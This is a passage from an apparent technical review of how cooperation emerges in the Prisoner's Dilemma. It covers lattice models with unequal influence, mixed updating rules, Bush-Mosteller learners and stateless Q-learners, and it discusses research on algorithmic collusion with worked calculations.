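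Realpe-Gómez and colleagues also cite Anxo Sánchez's review of such experiments, which concludes that fixed lattices and networks do not support cooperation and that people do not take their neighbours' earnings into account. If that is right, people do not take the first step in the copying models, which is to compare neighbours' earnings. An edge cooperator that ignores the high earnings of the cooperators behind it has no reason to keep cooperating. Traulsen's group did analyse its participants' choices as a form of imitation, but found that people changed their action spontaneously much more often than most models assume.

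According to Sánchez's review, people are more likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours cooperated in the last round, but only if they cooperated themselves. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. The review adds that cooperation can last when people can change whom they are linked to, which a fixed lattice does not allow.

This behaviour is hard to distinguish from a simpler reaction to one's own payoff, because players can often work out from their earnings how many neighbours cooperated. Horita and colleagues compared the two explanations using data from 100 people who played for 20 rounds in groups of four. Models in which people learned only from their own payoffs fitted the data about as well as moody conditional cooperation did, particularly when the groups changed every round.

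## Unequal influence and mixed updating rules

In the lattice models discussed so far, every agent follows the same rule and has the same influence on its neighbours. People, however, copy some neighbours more readily than others, and they do not all decide in the same way. In simulations, unequal influence can raise cooperation considerably, while mixing different rules often lowers it.

### Agents whose neighbours rarely copy them

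Szolnoki and Szabó (2007), in *Cooperation enhanced by inhomogeneous activity of teaching for evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma games*, added one factor to the noisy copying rule. (The paper first appeared as a preprint in 2006.) Before each run, the program marks a random fraction ν of the agents as type B and the rest as type A. An agent x that picks a neighbour y copies it with probability

w_y / (1 + exp[(U_x − U_y)/K]),

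where w_y is 1 if y is of type A and w if y is of type B, with w between 0 and 1. If w is 0.1, agents copy a type-B neighbour only a tenth as often as a type-A neighbour with the same payoff.

The two types are otherwise identical. They play Nowak and May's game with the same number of neighbours and compare payoffs with the same noise K. They also learn equally fast, because w depends only on the agent being imitated. Agents keep their type throughout a run.

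Cooperation settles at the same level whether everyone is fully influential (ν = 0) or equally uninfluential (ν = 1), although the population takes longer to reach it at ν = 1. Any difference at intermediate values of ν must therefore come from unequal influence. On the Kagome lattice with b = 1.03 and K = 0.5, cooperation peaked near ν = 0.5. Lowering w raised this peak until it levelled off, and in some cases defectors died out.

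The effect is strongest when agents make many errors. Cooperators and defectors coexist between two thresholds of b. If all agents are equally influential, both thresholds approach 1 as K grows. With ν = 0.5 and w = 0.1, both stayed above 1 on the Kagome and square lattices, even in the high-noise limit. The effect vanishes as K approaches 0, so unequal influence does not help cooperators survive on the square lattice at very low noise.

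It is less clear whether the two thresholds meet at high noise. The original paper reports a common limit, but Szabó and Szolnoki (2008), in *Cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with two types of players*, report two separate limits. They used w = 0.02 instead of 0.1, which might explain the difference. But they also cite the original pair approximation as support, and according to the original paper, that approximation brings the thresholds together.

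### Why the mean-field calculation misses the effect

Szolnoki and Szabó note that mean-field theory cannot reproduce the higher thresholds, and a short calculation shows why. Let c_A and c_B be the shares of cooperators among the two types. With random partners, an agent's payoff depends on its action and not on its type, and both types choose models from the same population. Defectors of either type therefore turn to cooperation at the same rate G, and cooperators of either type turn to defection at the same rate L. This gives

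dc_A/dt = (1 − c_A)G − c_A L,

and the same equation for c_B. Subtracting one from the other,

d(c_A − c_B)/dt = −(G + L)(c_A − c_B).

Any difference between the types disappears over time. After that, unequal influence only multiplies the speed of change by the average influence, 1 − ν + νw, which is 0.55 for ν = 0.5 and w = 0.1. The transition from full cooperation to full defection remains at b = 1.

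The difference persists on a lattice, where Szolnoki and Szabó found that influential agents cooperated more often than the others whenever both actions survived. Approximations that track the types of agent separately on pairs or triangles of neighbours reproduce the higher thresholds, so the effect depends on how an influential agent's neighbours differ from the rest of the population.

### Teaching, learning and links

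Szolnoki and Szabó also tried three other ways of making agents unequal. They compared all four on the square lattice with w = 0.1, half of the agents or links reduced, and K = 1:

| What the factor w reduces | Placement | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| How often others copy a type-B agent | Random | Large increase |
| How often a type-B agent copies others | Random | Little change |
| Copying in both directions along some links | Random | Little change |
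| How often others copy a type-B agent | Checkerboard | Increase at low b, decrease at high b |

Slow learners alone thus make hardly any difference. One likely reason is that their neighbours do not copy them more often. Suppose an agent has one influential and three uninfluential neighbours, all with equal payoffs. With w = 0.1, 1/(1 + 3 × 0.1), or 77%, of the actions it copies come from the influential neighbour. If the agents differ only in how fast they learn, each neighbour accounts for 25%.

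On the checkerboard, type-A agents have only type-B neighbours and vice versa, so type B teaching slowly is equivalent to type A learning slowly. The arrangement also means that no two influential agents are neighbours, which turned out to matter in later work.

### How influential defectors lose

Szolnoki and Szabó examined how often each arrangement of neighbouring pairs occurred and how fast it changed, but could not find "a simple and concise explanation". Two years after the preprint, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2008) proposed one in *Diversity of reproduction rate supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game on complex networks*. They suggested that influential agents behave like the hubs of a scale-free network, whose neighbours tend to copy their action. This helps a cooperator but hurts a defector, who runs out of neighbours to exploit.

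Suppose two influential agents, one cooperating and one defecting, are side by side on a square lattice, each with three other neighbours. If two of each agent's other neighbours cooperate, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector earns 3b. But once all three have copied the influential agent next to them, the cooperator earns 3 and the defector only b. With b = 1.05 and K = 1, the defector then copies the cooperator with probability 0.88, and the cooperator copies the defector with probability 0.12.

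The simulations fit this account. On small-world networks (lattices with some links rewired at random) and on scale-free networks, cooperators were over-represented among the influential agents whenever cooperation and defection both survived. On a scale-free network where agents compared average payoffs per link, reducing the influence of half the agents let cooperators survive up to b = 1.26 instead of 1.09.

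The explanation also implies that influential agents should be neither too common nor too rare, because many of them would disturb each other's followers, while with only a few, a cooperator would seldom get the chance to convert an influential defector. In *Restricted connections among distinguished players support cooperation*, Perc, Szolnoki and Szabó (2008) made such chances more frequent by letting an influential agent occasionally try to pass its action to a distant influential agent. With 12% influential agents, w = 0.01 for the rest and a 3% chance of using such a shortcut, more than half the population cooperated at every b up to 2. More frequent shortcuts worked less well because they brought the population closer to random mixing.

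In these runs, the neighbours of influential defectors first turned to defection, and the influential defectors then turned to cooperation. Perc and colleagues argue that this happens only if influential agents make up less than about 14% of the population. At that density, a lattice has no room for another influential agent if no two may be neighbours or share a neighbour. This cannot be a sharp limit, because the model places influential agents at random. At a density of 12%, only about 0.88¹², or 22%, of them have no other influential agent that close.

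The best share of influential agents also depends on the number of neighbours. Szabó and Szolnoki compared 4, 8 and 24 neighbours at b = 1.05. With 24, cooperators died out when all agents had equal influence, but survived when about 20% were influential and the rest had well under half as much influence. Larger neighbourhoods normally favour defectors, but they also give each influential agent more followers. Even with 24 neighbours, influential agents seldom meet if they are rare. *Motion of influential players can support cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) overcomes this by letting them move.

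### Influence that grows with success

All these models assign influence at the start, but in *Coevolution of teaching activity promotes cooperation*, Szolnoki and Perc (2008) let it develop. Every agent on a square lattice begins with an influence of 0.01 and gains a fixed amount Δw each time a neighbour copies it. Everyone's influence stops changing as soon as one agent reaches 1, which typically took around 100 rounds. The agents' actions continued to evolve after that.

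At b = 1.05 and K = 0.1, cooperators died out without this growth. They did best when Δw was about 0.07, so that an agent needed 15 successes to reach an influence of 1. Much smaller steps left the agents too similar, and with much larger ones the process stopped before more than a few agents had gained any influence. At the best value, influence followed an exponential distribution, with many weak agents and a few strong ones.

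Cooperation survived at higher temptations than in the fixed version with half the agents at w = 0.1. Growth itself may not be the cause, because the range of influence also differed. The strongest agents had up to 100 times the influence of the weakest in the new model, compared with 10 times in the old one, and the earlier simulations had shown that lowering w below 0.1 could raise cooperation.

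Agents with growing influence also fit the definition of memoryless only loosely, since for the first hundred rounds an agent's influence is a running count of its past successes. In *Coevolutionary games*, a review of models in which something besides the agents' actions evolves, Perc and Szolnoki (2009) warn against rules that favour cooperators by design. This rule does not, because cooperators and defectors gain the same amount of influence from each success. In *Making new connections towards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2008), successful agents gain new links instead of greater influence, and this helps cooperation only up to a certain number of links.

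Szolnoki and Perc conclude that it "seems just" to ask less fortunate people to accept large differences in status, so long as the leaders cooperate. Their simulations do not support that conclusion, because they show how actions spread under one copying rule and do not measure fairness.

### Slow learners with many links

Slow learning can matter if the slow learners are also well connected. In *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation*, Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which a cooperator pays a cost to give each neighbour a benefit. They asked how large the benefit must be, relative to the cost, before a lone cooperator is more likely to take over the population than it would be by chance.

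When all agents revised equally often, scale-free networks needed the highest ratio and lattices the lowest among the four kinds of network tested. When each agent revised at a rate inversely proportional to its number of links, the order reversed. At these rates, a hub that starts to cooperate keeps cooperating long enough for its neighbours to copy it. When hubs revised more often than other agents, cooperation was harder than with equal rates.

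In *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, Wang (2026) gave every agent its own weight θ on its own payoff when choosing whom to copy. If all payoffs are equal, an agent keeps its action with probability θ, so a high θ makes it a slow learner. On a scale-free network, cooperation did better when hubs had the highest weights, unless the average weight was low. On a regular network, where every agent has the same number of links, unequal weights had no effect. This agrees with Szolnoki and Szabó's result for slow learners on lattices. Both Wang and Meng et al. assume that payoffs affect copying only very slightly, so their results may not hold for agents who respond strongly to payoffs.

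### Fixed mixtures of rules

The simplest mixture adds copying agents to Fort's randomly mixed population of switching agents. A copying cooperator starts defecting the first time it meets a defector, and a copying defector never changes. All the copying agents end up as permanent defectors, so c = (1−d)/2 applies again, where d is their share of the population. If half the agents copy, c is 0.25, and the copying agents average 2 per game while the switching agents average 1.375.

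Amaral and Javarone (2017), in *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games*, mixed noisy copying agents with another kind of self-directed agent. The self-directed agents calculate what the other action would have earned against the same neighbours, and are more likely to switch the more they would have gained. They use only their own payoffs, but they need more information than win-stay lose-shift agents, which don't consider what the other action would have earned.

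With random partners, a few such agents are enough to keep some cooperation going. Solving Amaral and Javarone's equation for R = 1, S = P = 0, T = 1.5 and noise of 0.1 gives these levels:

| Share of self-directed agents | c |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.24 |

But this depends on the weak dilemma, where an agent that meets only defectors earns 0 whether it cooperates or defects, and so chooses at random. If S is lowered to −0.5, the same equation gives less than 1% cooperation even when every agent is self-directed.

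On a square lattice, for every temptation T between about 0.8 and 1.04, some mixture of the two rules produced less cooperation than either rule alone. (Only values above 1 belong to the Prisoner's Dilemma.) At these temptations, cooperation among copying agents depends on compact clusters, which self-directed agents break up by trying defection inside them. Above 1.04, copying agents lose all cooperation, and a population of only self-directed agents cooperated most. The same drop from mixing appeared on a triangular lattice, a random network and a scale-free network. Amaral and Javarone add that an earlier study found a similar drop when it mixed copying with win-stay lose-shift in a public goods game.

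Mixing two copying rules can reduce cooperation. In *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Moyano and Sánchez (2008) put unconditional and proportional imitators together on a lattice with four neighbours per site and synchronous updating. Replacing a quarter of the unconditional imitators with proportional ones reduced cooperation for every b from 1 to 3/2, and replacing as few as 1% had a similar effect.

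Combining switching and copying within each agent works better. In *Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, only dissatisfied agents copy. Liu and colleagues report almost full cooperation up to b = 1.2 when the reference payoff A is 0.6 per neighbour. At A = 0.4, about 70% cooperated up to b = 1.6. At A = 0.8, too few agents were satisfied, and cooperation collapsed much as it does under ordinary copying.

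Under the combined rule, each cooperator in a 2 by 2 block earns 2 and is satisfied if A is at most 0.5. The defectors beside the block earn b and are dissatisfied if A is above b/4. When A is between these limits, the block can never shrink, while the defectors around it keep looking for someone to copy. At A = 0.6 the block would not hold, so the high cooperation there depends on starting with larger groups of cooperators.

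### When agents can copy the rule as well

Moyano and Sánchez also let agents take over a neighbour's updating rule whenever they copied its action. With random partners this changes nothing, and everyone ends up defecting. (Their proof gives cooperators a payoff equal to the share of imitators, where it should be the share of cooperators. With that corrected, the payoff gap shrinks as cooperators disappear, so the last of them decline more slowly than the exponential rate in the paper.)

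Proportional imitation usually spread on the lattice. It nearly eliminated a rule under which agents copy each neighbour with a probability proportional to that neighbour's payoff, even when only a quarter of the agents started as proportional imitators. It also became more common when competing with unconditional imitation, but seldom replaced it completely. Its spread was bad for cooperation, since a population of only proportional imitators lost all its cooperators on this lattice.

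Unconditional imitation did better against the payoff-weighted rule. At b = 1.2, with only 12% unconditional imitators at the start, cooperation disappeared when rules were fixed. When agents could also copy rules, unconditional imitation took over and about three quarters of the population cooperated. For b between about 1.25 and 4/3, the final level of cooperation was higher than in a population that started with only unconditional imitators.

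Moyano and Sánchez suspected that a rule spreads if its users seldom change, because they then also keep the rule. Proportional imitators do change less often than the others. To test the idea, the researchers made payoff-weighted copiers revise less often. These copiers beat the proportional imitators when they revised only once every 100 rounds, but still lost when they revised once every 10. But when ordinary unconditional imitators competed with slow ones, the slow ones never took over completely. Changing rarely therefore helps a rule to spread, but it cannot be the only reason that a rule spreads.

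Selection between rules favoured cooperation more clearly when the rules differed only in noise. In *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*, Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov (2009) gave each agent its own noise level K and let agents copy a neighbour's action and its K independently. One value of K always took over if some agents started with a K at which cooperators could survive. On the square lattice, this value was close to the one that gives the most cooperation when all agents share it. On the Kagome lattice, the lowest available K took over when b was above 1.182, which again gave about the highest possible cooperation. In *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*, Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009) found similar agreement between the selected K and the most cooperative K on several lattices.

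Competition between copying and self-directed rules is harder to study in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Imitate or innovate*, Danku, Wang and Szolnoki (2018) let noisy copying compete with noisy best response on a lattice, but they left this game out because the population practically always ends in full defection. In the snowdrift game, best response spread at most values of the temptation payoff, since it lets neighbours settle into opposite actions. Copying usually won in the stag hunt, where R > T > P > S and neighbours do best by matching each other.

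Researchers are still studying such contests. In *When groups attract* (2026), agents copy both an action and a rule for choosing whom to imitate, which is based on either individual success or group success. *The Cooperation Ceiling* suggests further work on populations that mix copying rules with rules based on an agent's own payoffs.

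## Reinforcement learners that keep no record of past rounds

In nearly all the models so far, an agent's response to a payoff is fixed in advance. A reinforcement learner instead stores a number for each action, raising it when the action earns a high payoff and lowering it when the payoff is low. The higher the number, the more likely the agent is to play that action. A stateless learner has a single set of these numbers, which it uses in every round regardless of what happened in the round before.

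Past payoffs still affect a stateless learner, because each one changes the numbers it stores. But the learner cannot recover particular rounds or partners from these numbers, and it cannot base its next move on a partner's last move. Economists call such learners memoryless. Under this report's stricter definition, a learner that stores only its probability of cooperating counts as memoryless, and one that stores a value for each action counts only loosely.

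### The Bush-Mosteller rule

The psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller developed the simplest learning rule in the 1950s. In the version with a reference payoff A, the agent first turns its payoff π into a stimulus s = (π − A)/M, where M is the largest possible distance between a payoff and A. If it has just played an action that it had probability p_a of playing, the new probability is

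p_a + l·s·(1 − p_a) if s is positive, and p_a + l·s·p_a if s is negative.

The learning rate l lies between 0 and 1. With the standard payoffs and A = 2.25, M is 2.75. For an agent that cooperates with probability 0.6 and has l = 0.5, one step looks like this:

| Agent | Partner | Payoff | Stimulus | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
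| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | −0.82 | 0.35 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | −0.45 | 0.69 |

If the stimulus is always rounded to 1 or −1 and l is 1, this becomes the switching rule. The difference is that a learner responds more strongly to a payoff further from the reference, which lowers cooperation. When learning is slow and partners are random, all agents end up with about the same probability c, and the expected change per game is

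l(1−c)(5 − 10c − 12c²)/11.

This is zero at c ≈ 0.35, compared with 0.5 under the switching rule. Being exploited discourages cooperation more than mutual defection discourages defection, and a payoff of 5 strongly encourages defection.

Two learners who always play each other can do better, because each round of mutual cooperation makes the next more likely and a lucky run can become permanent. The odds depend heavily on the learning rate, l. If both agents start with a 0.35 probability of cooperating, the chance that they both cooperate in every round from the start is about 1 in 500 with l = 1 and about 1 in 180,000 with l = 0.5. In a large mixed population, all the agents would need such a lucky run at the same time.

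### Reference payoffs that adapt

Agents can also adjust their reference payoffs from experience. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) studied two such players who meet repeatedly, and called these reference payoffs aspirations. A player may change its action only if its payoff falls below its aspiration, and the probability of a change depends on the size of the shortfall. Aspirations also occasionally change at random. If aspirations adapt slowly enough and the random changes are rare enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run.

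An example with the standard payoffs suggests why. Suppose both players defect and expect a payoff of 1. A random move raises one player's reference slightly, so it becomes dissatisfied and tries cooperating. Its partner earns 5 and starts to expect a little more than 1. When the first player returns to defection, both earn 1 again and are dissatisfied, so they may switch to cooperation together. Both then earn 3, which satisfies them, and their references climb towards 3.

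A random move can also disrupt cooperation and lead both players to defect for a while. But they still expect nearly 3, so a payoff of 1 leaves them dissatisfied, and they keep switching until they cooperate again. Mutual defection would become satisfactory only if their reference payoffs fell by almost 2, and slow adaptation makes that unlikely.

Fast adaptation removes this protection. Suppose each player expects to earn what it earned in the previous round and always switches its move when it earns less. After one accidental defection, two cooperators enter a four-round cycle in which they both defect, one exploits the other, they both defect again, and then the roles reverse. Each player averages a payoff of 1.75 per round, and they never return to mutual cooperation.

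Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1999), in *The efficiency of adapting aspiration levels*, asked more generally when selection or learning acting on the reference payoff leads to an efficient outcome. Their results for two-player, two-action games suggest that in many social interactions, rules based only on an agent's own payoff are not enough to produce one. Karandikar and colleagues' result is therefore an exception that depends on slow adaptation and on meeting the same partner again.

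When slow Bush-Mosteller learners meet random partners, letting their reference payoff follow average income does not increase cooperation. The balance condition becomes 2c² − 10c + 3 = 0, and the cooperation level c settles at 0.32, slightly below its level with a fixed reference of 2.25. This agrees with the earlier result of Vega-Redondo and Palomino.

### Q-learning

Q-learning, one of the standard methods in machine learning, needs no reference payoff. The agent stores a value Q_C for cooperating and Q_D for defecting, and compares them with each other. After playing action a and earning r, it replaces Q_a with

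Q_a + α[r + γ·max(Q_C, Q_D) − Q_a].

Here α is the learning rate and γ, the discount factor, is the weight on future payoffs. The value of the other action stays as it was. Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, Q_C = 25 and Q_D = 20. A cooperator that earns 0 compares 25 with 0 + 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, and lowers Q_C to 24.75. (The values are far above any single payoff because they estimate a discounted total. Earning 3 in every round is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.)

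Most studies use ε-greedy exploration. With probability 1 − ε the agent plays the action with the higher value, and with probability ε it picks one of the two at random. When ε = 0.1, it plays the lower-valued action in 5% of rounds.

When γ is 0, each action's value is a weighted average of the payoffs it has earned, with recent payoffs weighted most. At α = 0.1, a payoff loses half its weight after the agent has used the same action about seven more times. This takes seven or eight rounds for the action the agent currently plays but about 140 for the other, so its estimate for the other action can depend on very old payoffs.

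### How two learners fall into step

Facing a partner with a fixed probability of cooperating, a Q-learner would find out that defection pays more. Two learners can mislead each other because each one's payoffs depend on what the other is learning. The following example uses the standard payoffs with α = 0.1 and γ = 0. Two agents have been cooperating, and both have Q_C = 3 and Q_D = 2.9 when agent A experiments with defection:

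| Round | A | B | A's Q_C and Q_D afterwards | B's Q_C and Q_D afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | 3.00 and 3.11 | 2.70 and 2.90 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 3.00 and 2.90 | 2.70 and 2.71 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 2.70 and 2.90 | 2.70 and 2.94 |
| 4 | Defects | Defects | 2.70 and 2.71 | 2.70 and 2.75 |
| 5 | Defects | Defects | 2.70 and 2.54 | 2.70 and 2.57 |
| 6 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2.73 and 2.54 | 2.73 and 2.57 |

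The experiment succeeds, so both agents soon defect. Mutual defection then lowers the value of defecting, while the value of cooperating stays close to what it was when both cooperated. After round 5, both agents see cooperation as better and return to it together, without having punished each other or remembering who defected first.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) calls this spontaneous coupling. In the paper's game, two players each have 2 dollars and choose whether to put them into a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2, then split equally, so the payoffs are R = 2g, S = g, T = 2 + g and P = 2. In simulations with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the learners settled on defection when g was low. At higher g, they cooperated most of the time, with irregular bouts of defection.

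To explain this, Banchio and Mantegazza replaced the random updates with their expected values, which is accurate when the learning rate is very small, and assumed that both learners start with the same values. Mutual defection is then always a possible end state. A second one exists, in which each learner's two values are equal and play alternates between cooperation and defection, if

ε < 1 − √((2−g)/g).

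Starting values decide which of the two the learners reach. A recalculation confirms the condition, and the same method extends to the standard payoffs, which are not part of this family:

| Payoffs (R,S,T,P) | Exploration ε must be below | Time spent cooperating at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (2.4,1.2,3.2,2), g = 1.2 | 0.18 | 86% |
| (3,1.5,3.5,2), g = 1.5 | 0.42 | 97% |
| (3.6,1.8,3.8,2), g = 1.8 | 0.67 | 99% |
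| (3,0,5,1), standard | 0.35 | 94% |

(The last column gives the share of time in which cooperation is the action both learners would choose without exploring.)

The assumption of equal starting values matters a great deal. Suppose that B in the example has Q_D = 1 instead of 2.9, because it has hardly tried defection against a cooperator. When A starts to defect, B keeps cooperating and earning 0. After eleven such rounds B's Q_C has fallen to 0.94, below its Q_D, and B defects from then on. A's Q_C is still 3, so A goes back to cooperation several times, but it now earns 0 each time, until it too defects permanently.

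### Exploration, learning rate and feedback

Xu and Zhao's *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024, revised August 2026) tested Banchio and Mantegazza's predictions in the same game. The predictions fitted the results at the original settings but much less well at others. The theory predicts more cooperation with less exploration, but when Xu and Zhao lowered the exploration rate ε from 0.1 to 0.00001, cooperation appeared only for g of about 1.6 and above, instead of from just above 1. The theory also predicts that the discount factor makes no difference, but lowering it from 0.99 to 0.01 substantially reduced cooperation for g up to 1.6.

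With ε at 0.00001, lowering the learning rate α from 0.05 to 0.005 restricted cooperation to g of about 1.8 and above, even though the theory describes very small learning rates and a lower α should have brought the simulations closer to it. Xu and Zhao attribute this to randomness in the real updates, which makes two learners that start out equal drift apart. Once they are far enough apart, they can fall into mutual defection, as in the example with unequal values.

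Whether agents cooperate depends on how they explore as well as how often. Under Boltzmann exploration, an agent tries an action less often the further its estimated value falls below that of the best action. This helps sustain cooperation, because an agent that assigns defection a low value rarely tries it. According to Xu and Zhao, Dolgopolov showed that mutual cooperation can then survive in the long run under certain conditions. *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) derives an exact relationship between the learning rate and the payoffs that determines whether stateless learners end up cooperating or defecting once they stop exploring.

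In the simplest case, with α = 1 and γ = 0, each value is just the last payoff from that action. A single agent can end mutual cooperation by trying defection, which looks worse by R − P. To end mutual defection, both agents must try cooperation at once, although it looks worse to each by P − S. Mutual cooperation is therefore more durable than mutual defection if R − P is greater than 2(P − S). With the standard payoffs, both sides equal 2.

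Stateless learners do not cooperate when they also get feedback about the actions they did not take. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, simulated two stateless learners that set prices and placed no weight on future profits. Their costs were 2, they could charge up to 10, and the competitive equilibria were at about 2.03 and 2.13. When each learner updated only the price it had charged, the median final price over 100 runs was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. When each also updated the other prices, using the profit each price would have earned, all 100 runs settled at 2.13 after about 105 rounds.

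Perfect feedback was not necessary. Asker and colleagues also tested learners that were told only that a higher price never sells more, which let them correct some of their values for prices they had not charged. These learners' final prices ranged from 2.03 to 3.84.

The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With feedback on both actions, each round moves Q_D − Q_C towards 2 if the partner cooperated and towards 1 if it defected. Even if Q_C starts 2 above Q_D, Q_D overtakes it in 7 to 11 rounds at α = 0.1. Banchio and Mantegazza similarly find that coupling disappears when a learner updates all its values at the same speed. Cooperation between stateless Q-learners therefore depends on the learners having poor information about defection.

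### Whether cooperation outlasts longer training

Xu and Zhao proved that when two learners explore at a small, constant rate ε, the share of time they spend in anything other than mutual defection approaches 0 as ε approaches 0. This is because a single exploratory move can start a chain of events that leads from cooperation to defection, while returning to cooperation takes at least two simultaneous exploratory moves. Mutual cooperation can last forever if the learners never explore. The proof covers the Prisoner's Dilemma and a class of pricing games and auctions.

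Even at an ordinary exploration rate of ε = 0.1, two defectors both try cooperation in the same round only once in 400 rounds on average. Solitary attempts are about 38 times as common, and each one earns the cooperator 0 and lowers the value it assigns to cooperating. With γ = 0 and α = 0.1, raising that value from 0 to above 1 takes four joint attempts with no solitary ones in between.

The theorem applies in the limit of rare exploration, so it does not rule out lasting cooperation at ε = 0.1, where Xu and Zhao's simulations still showed a lot of cooperation after 100,000 rounds. It also does not imply that learners will soon defect. Xu and Zhao used longer runs for rarer exploration, but at the end of billion-round runs with ε = 0.00001 and α = 0.05, learners with g of 1.6 or more were often still cooperating.

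Xu and Zhao describe the path to defection as a random walk, in which some experiments bring the learners closer and others set them back. The setbacks come from the term γ·max(Q_C, Q_D) in the update, which credits a poor action with most of the value of the agent's best one whenever the agent tries it, so bad actions keep regaining some of their appeal. The time to reach defection grows in proportion to the length of the walk if steps forward are more common than steps back, and exponentially with that length if steps back are more common.

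In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the wait before learners defect rises steeply with g, because defection gains less over cooperation as g grows. A higher learning rate α always shortens the wait at g = 1.4, but at g = 1.6 raising α can lengthen it over part of the range. With α = 0.005, learners eventually defected even at g = 1.87, where exploiting a cooperator earns 3.87 and mutual cooperation earns 3.74.

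A designer who sees two such learners cooperating after a million rounds therefore cannot conclude that they always will. Which learner explores also matters. In Xu and Zhao's pricing simulations, learners reached the competitive price much faster when one of them was barred from trying unprofitable prices, since its values had less chance to recover.

### Populations of learners

Coupling requires two learners whose Q-values change together. In a large, randomly mixed population of unsynchronized Q-learners, the fraction c of cooperators hardly changes from one game to the next. With γ = 0, each agent's Q_C then approaches 3c and its Q_D approaches 1 + 4c, which is always larger, so everyone learns to defect. Cooperation falls to a rate of ε/2, all of it from random exploration.

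Under random mixing, Bush-Mosteller learners keep cooperating with probability 0.35, as calculated above. A lattice does not change this if they learn slowly and respond to each game separately. When every neighbour cooperates with probability 0.35, an agent faces the same odds as in a mixed population, and the calculation shows that small differences between neighbours die out. Clusters protected agents that copied their neighbours, but they do not protect these learners, which cannot see what their neighbours earn.

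Mahmoodi, West and Gonzalez (2020), in *Selfish Algorithm and Emergence of Collective Intelligence*, reported much more cooperation among 20 learners whom the program paired at random, one pair at a time. The payoffs were R = 1, P = S = 0 and T between 1.1 and 1.9. An agent compares its latest payoff with the one before, which it usually earned against somebody else, and changes its propensity to repeat the action by

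χ × (latest − previous)/(latest + previous),

with χ = 200 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. An agent that defects and earns 1.5 after earning 1 therefore becomes more inclined to defect by 40 points. All agents began as defectors. After a million encounters, both players cooperated in 76% of games at T = 1.1 and in 45% at T = 1.9.

However, each agent has a separate propensity for each of the other 19, so it has to recognise its partner. A million encounters among 190 possible pairs is about 5,300 per pair, so the model is closer to 190 repeated games than to a population of strangers. Mahmoodi and colleagues attribute the cooperation to learning within pairs, and found that two agents' propensities to cooperate with each other were strongly correlated.

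The separate propensities seem essential. If an agent used one propensity p for everybody and learned in very small steps, the expected change in p per game would be proportional to −c²p(1−p)(T−1)/(T+1), which is never positive, so cooperation would die out. The steps in the model could be as large as a fifth of the scale, however, and steps of that size might preserve some cooperation by chance. The payoffs also make cooperation easier, because this is again the weak dilemma with P = S.

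Mutual cooperation at T = 1.9 rose further, to about 90% when agents could also learn whether to adopt their partner's decision and to 62% when they could instead learn whom to play with. Agents that could choose partners came to play mostly with one other agent. When Mahmoodi and colleagues made half the agents permanent defectors, partner choice protected the others best, because they learned to avoid the defectors. Both this protection and the original result were possible because agents could recognise one another, which memoryless agents cannot do.

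| Learners | Partners | Payoffs (R,S,T,P) | Final cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Bush-Mosteller, reference fixed at 2.25 | Random, or neighbours on a lattice | (3,0,5,1) | 35% of actions |
| Slow Bush-Mosteller, reference follows average income | Random | (3,0,5,1) | 32% of actions |
| Stateless Q-learners out of step | Random | (3,0,5,1) | 5% of actions at ε = 0.1 |
| Mahmoodi and colleagues' 20 agents, learning only | Random but recognised | (1,0,1.1,0) to (1,0,1.9,0) | Both cooperate in 76% to 45% of games |

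### Learners that see the last round

Many studies of cooperating algorithms use learners that are not stateless, because they observe what both players did in the last round. They store a value for each action after each of the four possible outcomes, eight numbers in all, so they can learn to punish and forgive. Usui and Ueda, in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, showed that such learning has three symmetric equilibria among deterministic strategies: permanent defection, the switching rule, and "grim", which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever.

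Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Q-learners can move from the first of these to the second. They assume self-play, meaning that both players choose from one shared table of values. Without exploration, the learners get there in three stages:

1. Both defect, and the value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards P/(1−γ). If the table starts with a higher value for cooperating in that situation, both players eventually switch to cooperation.
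2. After mutual cooperation the table still favours defection, so the players alternate between both cooperating and both defecting. This lowers the value of defecting after mutual cooperation until cooperating looks better.
3. They now cooperate after mutual cooperation as well, and continue to do so.

The starting values must lie in the right ranges. Bertrand and colleagues give an example using Banchio and Mantegazza's game with g = 1.8 and γ = 0.6. In it, the value of cooperating after mutual defection must start between 5 and 6.5, and the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation between 6.5 and 9. Alternating is worth 6.5, and if the value of cooperating after mutual defection started above that, the players could abandon cooperation during the second stage.

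With exploration, the learners still succeed with high probability if α and ε are small, but the theorem guarantees only that they reach the second or third stage. In simulations of 2,000 rounds with ε = 0.2, no runs ended in cooperation. Small neural networks trained by self-play also learned the switching rule, after about 6,000 steps.

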